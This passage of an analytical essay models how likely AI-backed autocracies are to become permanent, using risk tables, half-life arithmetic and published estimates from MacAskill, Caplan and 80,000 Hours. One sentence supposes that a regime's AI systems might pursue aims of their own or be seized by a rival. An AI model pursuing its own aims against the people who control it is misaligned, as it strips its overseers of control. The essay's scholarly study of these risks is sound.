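Becoming dominant is harder than staying dominant. In 1945 the United States had the only nuclear weapons and about half of the world's industrial output, but it did not try to rule the world. Its nuclear monopoly lasted four years. A future leader in AI might gain a larger advantage and be less restrained, but would still have to act before rivals caught up and without provoking a nuclear war. The other route to dominance in *AGI and Lock-in* is an agreement among most of the great powers, which would require rulers to give up the independence they had worked to secure.

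### Several AI-armed autocracies side by side

An autocracy may not need to dominate the world to become permanent if autocracies can deter one another. No country has conquered a state that had nuclear weapons. Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme in 2003 and fell in 2011 after a NATO bombing campaign, while North Korea kept its programme and its regime has survived. But nuclear weapons do not protect a regime from its own people and officials, as the Soviet collapse of 1991 showed. If AI protected nuclear-armed regimes from these internal threats as well, several autocracies might last indefinitely. George Orwell described such a world in *1984*, where three superstates are too evenly matched to conquer one another and use constant war to keep their own people poor and obedient.

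This arrangement would have some of the advantages of a world government. If no free country remained, people would have no better neighbour to compare their own country with. The rulers might also help one another, as Saudi Arabia helped Bahrain's monarchy in 2011 and Russia helped Niger's junta in 2026. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that the world's values might become stable without a single dominant power if technology had stopped advancing, people no longer died of old age, AI was easy to align with any goal, and no set of values gave its holders a competitive advantage.

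Until technology stopped advancing, each state would have to keep improving its AI to avoid falling behind, so it could not freeze its systems to protect the founder's values. A rival that made a breakthrough might find a way to disable the state's nuclear weapons. Rivals could also steal or corrupt the AI that ran its police, its strongest internal protection, and use it to attack the state.

More powers also mean more ways for deterrence to fail, because n powers form n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could fight. The table is based on the assumption that each pair independently has a 0.1 percent chance each year of a war that destroys at least one regime.

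| Powers | Pairs | Years until an even chance of such a war |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | about 690 |
| 3 | 3 | about 230 |
| 5 | 10 | about 70 |
| 10 | 45 | about 15 |

The 0.1 percent is only an illustration, and we cannot work out the true figure from the historical record. At least two states have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and no nuclear-armed state has destroyed another's regime in war. By the same rule as for AI systems that never failed a test, 77 years without such a war is compatible with a yearly risk anywhere from almost zero to 4 percent.

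Even if deterrence failed, autocracy could continue. The winners might divide the loser's territory and replace its regime with a similar one. If a single winner emerged with its forces mostly intact, it would be much closer to the unrivalled position that Finnveden and his coauthors assume.

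## What remains if several causes of failure are removed together

Nuclear weapons cannot stop a coup and loyal police cannot stop an invasion, so a regime that wanted to be permanent would have to deal with every cause of failure at once. We can estimate how much it would help to remove only some causes by adding up the yearly risk from each cause and then subtracting the risks from those removed.

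Suppose a hypothetical regime has a 7 percent chance of falling each year. That is higher than the average of just under 5 percent for autocracies since 1946, but slightly lower than the average for military or personalist regimes. Insiders account for 3.5 points of the 7 and public pressure for 2. Succession struggles, foreign action and all other causes, such as natural disasters, account for half a point each. The regime's numbers are invented, but they keep insiders as the main danger and foreign action as a rare one.

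Adding the risks gives 7 percent a year, which is slightly too high. A regime survives the year only if it escapes every cause. If the causes are independent, the chance of that is 0.965 × 0.98 × 0.995 × 0.995 × 0.995, or 93.2 percent, so the yearly risk is 6.8 percent. The simple sum is close enough here.

| Causes removed | Yearly risk left | Half-life | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
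|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 10 years | 1 in 1,400 | practically zero |
| Insiders | 3.5% | 19 years | 3% | practically zero |
| Insiders and public pressure | 1.5% | 46 years | 22% | 1 in 4 million |
| Insiders, public pressure and succession | 1% | 69 years | 37% | 1 in 23,000 |
| All of these and foreign action | 0.5% | 138 years | 61% | 1 in 150 |

A regime that no longer had to fear insiders, the public or succession struggles would still face a risk of about 1 percent a year of ending. At that rate, it would have an even chance of lasting 69 years, which is how long the Soviet Union existed. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, it would have to cut the remaining risk by 93 percent, to about 0.07 percent a year.

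How much a regime gains from removing one cause of failure depends on which others remain. If the regime solved only its succession problem, its half-life would rise by about nine months. If it had already dealt with insiders and the public, the same cut of half a percentage point in annual risk would add 23 years. As with life extension, the safest regimes would gain the most.

AI may well weaken every cause of failure without eliminating any of them. If it cut all five risks by 90 percent, the total annual risk would be 0.7 percent and the half-life about 99 years. This would help the regime more than removing three causes completely. To reach 0.07 percent, the regime would have to cut each risk by 99 percent, including the risks from foreign armies and natural disasters, which loyal police could do nothing about.

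### Where the sum misleads

Several causes often act together, as economic collapse, riots and defections did in Suharto's fall, but adding the risks assumes that each fall had only one cause. The archaeologist Tim Kohler, who worked on the study of 324 premodern states, argues in Washington State University's release that the commonly cited causes are often just triggers, and that whether they bring a state down depends on what is going on inside it.

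A technology that removes one cause of failure can also weaken another, so it can help a ruler more than the sum implies. Security forces defected in about half of the successful nonviolent campaigns that Stephan and Chenoweth studied. If half of the 2 points from public pressure depended on such defections, loyal AI soldiers would remove 4.5 points of risk instead of 3.5, and the half-life would rise to 27 years instead of 19.

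Other interactions work against the ruler, because people who cannot remove him in one way may find another. Officers who cannot stage a coup, for example, might ask a foreign power for help. Suppose the regime removed the 6 points of yearly risk that come from insiders, the public and succession, but a fifth of that risk came back in some other form. The yearly risk would then be 2.2 percent and the half-life 31 years, less than half the figure in the table.

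AI would also add dangers that past regimes did not face. The machines might all share the same fault, a rival might take control of them, or they might pursue aims of their own. An extra risk of 0.1 percent a year would make almost no difference to a regime that already faced a 7 percent risk, but it alone exceeds the 0.07 percent target.

### Whether the risk would keep falling

The half-lives in the table would be too short if a regime could use each period of safety to make itself safer. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill imagines the leaders of a world government who can make it very likely that they keep power for 10 years. They use those years to secure another 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

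A regime with a constant yearly risk of 1 percent has about a 10 percent chance of falling within ten years, and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. Suppose instead that each later period is twice as long as the one before but carries the same 10 percent risk. The regime would then have a 48 percent chance of surviving seven periods, which add up to 1,270 years. If the risk also halved with each period, to 5 percent, then 2.5 percent and so on, the regime would have about an 81 percent chance of never falling.

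So it matters a lot whether the risk keeps falling, and some evidence suggests that it can fall for a while. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* (2020) examines how long Roman emperors ruled before somebody killed them. If the risk had been constant, their times to a violent death would have followed an exponential curve, but a power law fitted better. Under the simplest power law, the yearly risk is inversely proportional to the time already served, so an emperor who faced a 4 percent risk after ten years would face 2 percent after twenty. The best-fitting version changed pattern at certain points, so the risk may not have fallen steadily.

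The emperors who survived longest may have been those few people wanted to kill, in which case no individual emperor grew safer. The careers of modern dictators also suggest that the decline in risk stops. Stalin became much safer from his colleagues in the 1930s, but he could not reduce his risk of a stroke. MacAskill would reply that Stalin lacked the technology to deal with the remaining risks. That may be right, but each doubling would also require the regime to prepare for threats twice as far ahead, including some that nobody had yet imagined.

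### Hidden differences between regimes

The average risk can also give a badly wrong forecast when regimes differ in ways nobody can see. Suppose that 20 regimes out of 1,000 cannot fall and the other 980 each face a 7 percent yearly risk. The average in the first year is 6.9 percent, which a researcher could hardly distinguish from a 7 percent risk for every regime. After 50 years, about 26 of the ordinary regimes are left, along with the 20 that cannot fall. After a century there is probably one ordinary regime or none, and after a thousand years practically every survivor is a regime that cannot fall.

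The true chance that a given regime lasts a thousand years is one in 50, but applying the average of 6.9 percent to every regime would put it below one in a million trillion trillion. The average describes the next few decades well because most regimes are ordinary, but it is no use for the far future because the ordinary regimes will be gone.

According to *Frailty or resilience?*, a study of health inequality in medieval London, demographers face the same problem with people, whose differing risks of death they call "frailty".

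Data on past regimes cannot rule out a small group that is much harder to topple. None of the roughly 40 ancient empires in Arbesman's data still exists, but if 7 percent of empires had been unable to fall, a sample of 40 would have included none of them about one time in 18. The sample is therefore compatible with the 2 percent in the example, although nobody has suggested what could have made an ancient empire immune to collapse. The example matters more for the future, because if AI made only one autocracy in 50 impossible to overthrow, that one would eventually outlast all the others.

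### What past failures can show

Every autocracy more than a few centuries old has either fallen or changed a great deal. Some scholars take this as evidence that large hierarchies have a deep tendency to fail, whatever finally brings them down. Luke Kemp, who assembled the data on premodern states, calls such societies Goliaths. In a talk at Stanford, he said they shared entrenched inequality before they collapsed (Stanford 2026). In his account, wealth turned into political power as it concentrated, and the people at the top extracted resources and enforced their rule by violence or coercion until the system became "hollowed out" and fell apart.

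If Kemp is right, a ruler who stopped every coup and protest would have dealt only with triggers, and his regime would keep weakening. But the mechanism Kemp describes may depend on human labour. Extraction weakens a state partly by exhausting the farmers, soldiers and taxpayers it relies on. A state that got its food, weapons and income from machines could treat its people just as badly and might not weaken.

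Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that a long life is not enough to keep values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly, and software "consistently rots" even though it does not age. These organizations are weak evidence about an AI-run regime, because their staff leave or die. Software is a better comparison, because an unchanged program stops working mostly when the systems around it change, and an unchanging regime could have the same problem.

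Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that past instability is not strong evidence that stability will be impossible. They list causes of that instability, including ageing rulers, rebellion and foreign enemies, and explain why each might disappear.

They also discuss changes in technology that favour new values. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more willing to accept hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This cause would disappear once society had invented everything important, or earlier if one coalition was already so dominant that no invention could help a weak group overtake it. Until then, a regime might try to keep new technology out, which can work for a long time, but only while stronger outsiders leave it alone. Japan almost completely suppressed guns for a long time while it was fairly isolated,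 but it rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

Finnveden and his coauthors say that their list of causes is not exhaustive. This is a weakness, because the sum of risks omits any unlisted cause, and even a rare one could push the true total above the target of 0.07 percent a year.

MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but always settles in one slot. He thinks new technology could bring history to rest in a similar way. The comparison shows that long instability can end, but not that history works like a roulette wheel. We know the ball will settle because friction slows it, whereas MacAskill's argument depends on technology that does not exist yet.

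The universal failure of past regimes does little to settle this dispute, because both sides would have expected it. All past regimes should have fallen if hierarchies have a deep tendency to fail, but also if regimes fail because they depend on mortal and disloyal people, since every past regime did. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need regimes that had removed the human causes of failure.

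Past regimes have removed only some of the causes of failure. Primogeniture protected European kings from their rivals, but nearly all of their monarchies still fell or lost their power in other ways. This fits the idea that other causes take over when one disappears. But soldiers, voters and foreign enemies could still bring down these monarchies or take their power, so the case is weak evidence about a regime that had dealt with all of these threats.

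History is therefore a good guide to a regime that uses AI to replace some of the people it depends on. Such a regime would probably last longer than others but eventually fall. For a regime that depended on no one, we would need evidence from engineering, above all about whether its AI could stay loyal.

### Published estimates

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from an organization that gives career advice, multiplies three rough guesses about the next century:

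- a 25 percent chance that future technology, particularly AI, makes it possible for a regime to entrench itself permanently
- a 25 percent chance that a leader or group tries to do so
- a 5 percent chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed

The result is 0.3 percent, though the 80,000 Hours article gives its conclusion as below 1 percent and calls all three numbers very uncertain. It considers success unlikely because a would-be permanent dictator would have to solve hard technical problems, defeat fierce resistance, and head off social and technical changes that nobody can foresee.

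Finnveden and his coauthors are more confident that the technology will work, and MacAskill thinks it fairly likely that somebody would use it. A reader who agreed with them might replace the two 25 percent figures with 60 and 75 percent, which would raise the result to 2.3 percent. Also raising the chance of success from 5 to 50 percent would bring it to 23 percent. There is therefore most room to disagree about the chance that an attempt would succeed.

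The philosopher Eric Schliesser would keep that number low. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), he rejects the assumption that most of the great powers would agree to set up a lasting institution, because he thinks it utopian to expect near world peace under the stress of climate change. He also objects that MacAskill treats technology as the cause of lock-in and neglects institutions that keep power divided. MacAskill's example of an open period, China's Hundred Schools of Thought, was also the time of the Warring States, when no empire could impose one view.

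MacAskill's 2025 paper describes several routes that do not need such an agreement. One country could gain a small lead in AI that grew into an overwhelming one. Two rivals could sign a treaty and have AI enforce it, if each could inspect the other's systems. Or defence might become so much easier than attack that no state could conquer another. He admits that periods when defence had the advantage have always been temporary, since attackers eventually overcame both castles and trenches. Schliesser's objection is strong against the version that depends on an agreement, but much weaker against a country that no longer needs anyone's consent.

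The 80,000 Hours estimate also leaves out some kinds of permanent autocracy. The article describes a large country whose government entrenches itself without dominating the world, but its calculation requires a decisive advantage over rivals. The calculation also covers only totalitarian regimes. MacAskill thinks a future dictator might not need totalitarian methods to suppress public pressure, because he could design the population, which might consist mostly of AI systems, to support him.

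In his chapter, which 80,000 Hours quotes, Caplan also says how his 5 percent estimate of the chance of a thousand-year world totalitarian government would change under different conditions.

| Condition | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| No condition | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
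| The number of independent countries does not fall in the next thousand years | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

Genetic screening changes his estimate by a factor of about two, while the number of countries changes it by a factor of 250. If the number of countries could only stay the same or fall to one, his overall 5 percent would imply about a 20 percent chance of a single world government. His forecast therefore depends mostly on how likely he thinks a world government is. He made it in 2008, long before current AI, and described it as guesswork.

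The two estimates are closer than they look. If the 0.3 percent risk from 80,000 Hours applied to each of the next ten centuries, it would add up to about 3 percent, compared with Caplan's 5 percent. The comparison is crude, since Caplan and 80,000 Hours define the outcome differently and the risk is unlikely to be the same in every century.

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking power. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. It would shrink by a third on average if, for example, there were a one in three chance that events before 2100 would settle the long-run outcome completely and a two in three chance that they would settle nothing. The settled outcome could also be a good one, so this is not a one in three chance of permanent dictatorship.

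### The same tools in a democracy

Technology that could make an autocracy permanent could also protect a democracy. Finnveden and his coauthors suggest that an institution could resist every change except those its members endorse, for example by democratic vote, and that people might want to secure some basic human rights in this way. A country's military AI could enforce a constitution against a president who refused to leave office. MacAskill thinks the framers of the US Constitution may have shaped the very long-run future, if AI-enforced institutions are one day based on their liberal ideas.

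Hanson worries that a central power strong enough to limit competition between countries, so that people have time to reflect, could itself cause the lock-in it was supposed to prevent. Caplan warned in a post on Econlib that turning to world government to handle global catastrophes could pave the way for totalitarianism. 80,000 Hours takes this warning seriously but thinks strong international institutions may be necessary anyway, and says it does not know how to weigh one risk against the other.

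Democracies may start with an advantage. Kemp's publisher, Penguin Random House, lists among his findings that more democratic societies tend to be more resilient. But a democracy would need much more protection if autocracy became permanent. Suppose a democratic country has a 0.5 percent chance each year of becoming an autocracy, and an autocratic one has a 2 percent chance of becoming a democracy. Over the long run, the country would be democratic about 80 percent of the time. If its autocracies could never fall, it would have an even chance of losing democracy for good within 138 years. To have an even chance of staying democratic for a thousand years, it would have to cut its yearly risk of becoming an autocracy from 0.5 percent to 0.07 percent, the same yearly risk of falling that would give an autocracy an even chance of lasting that long.
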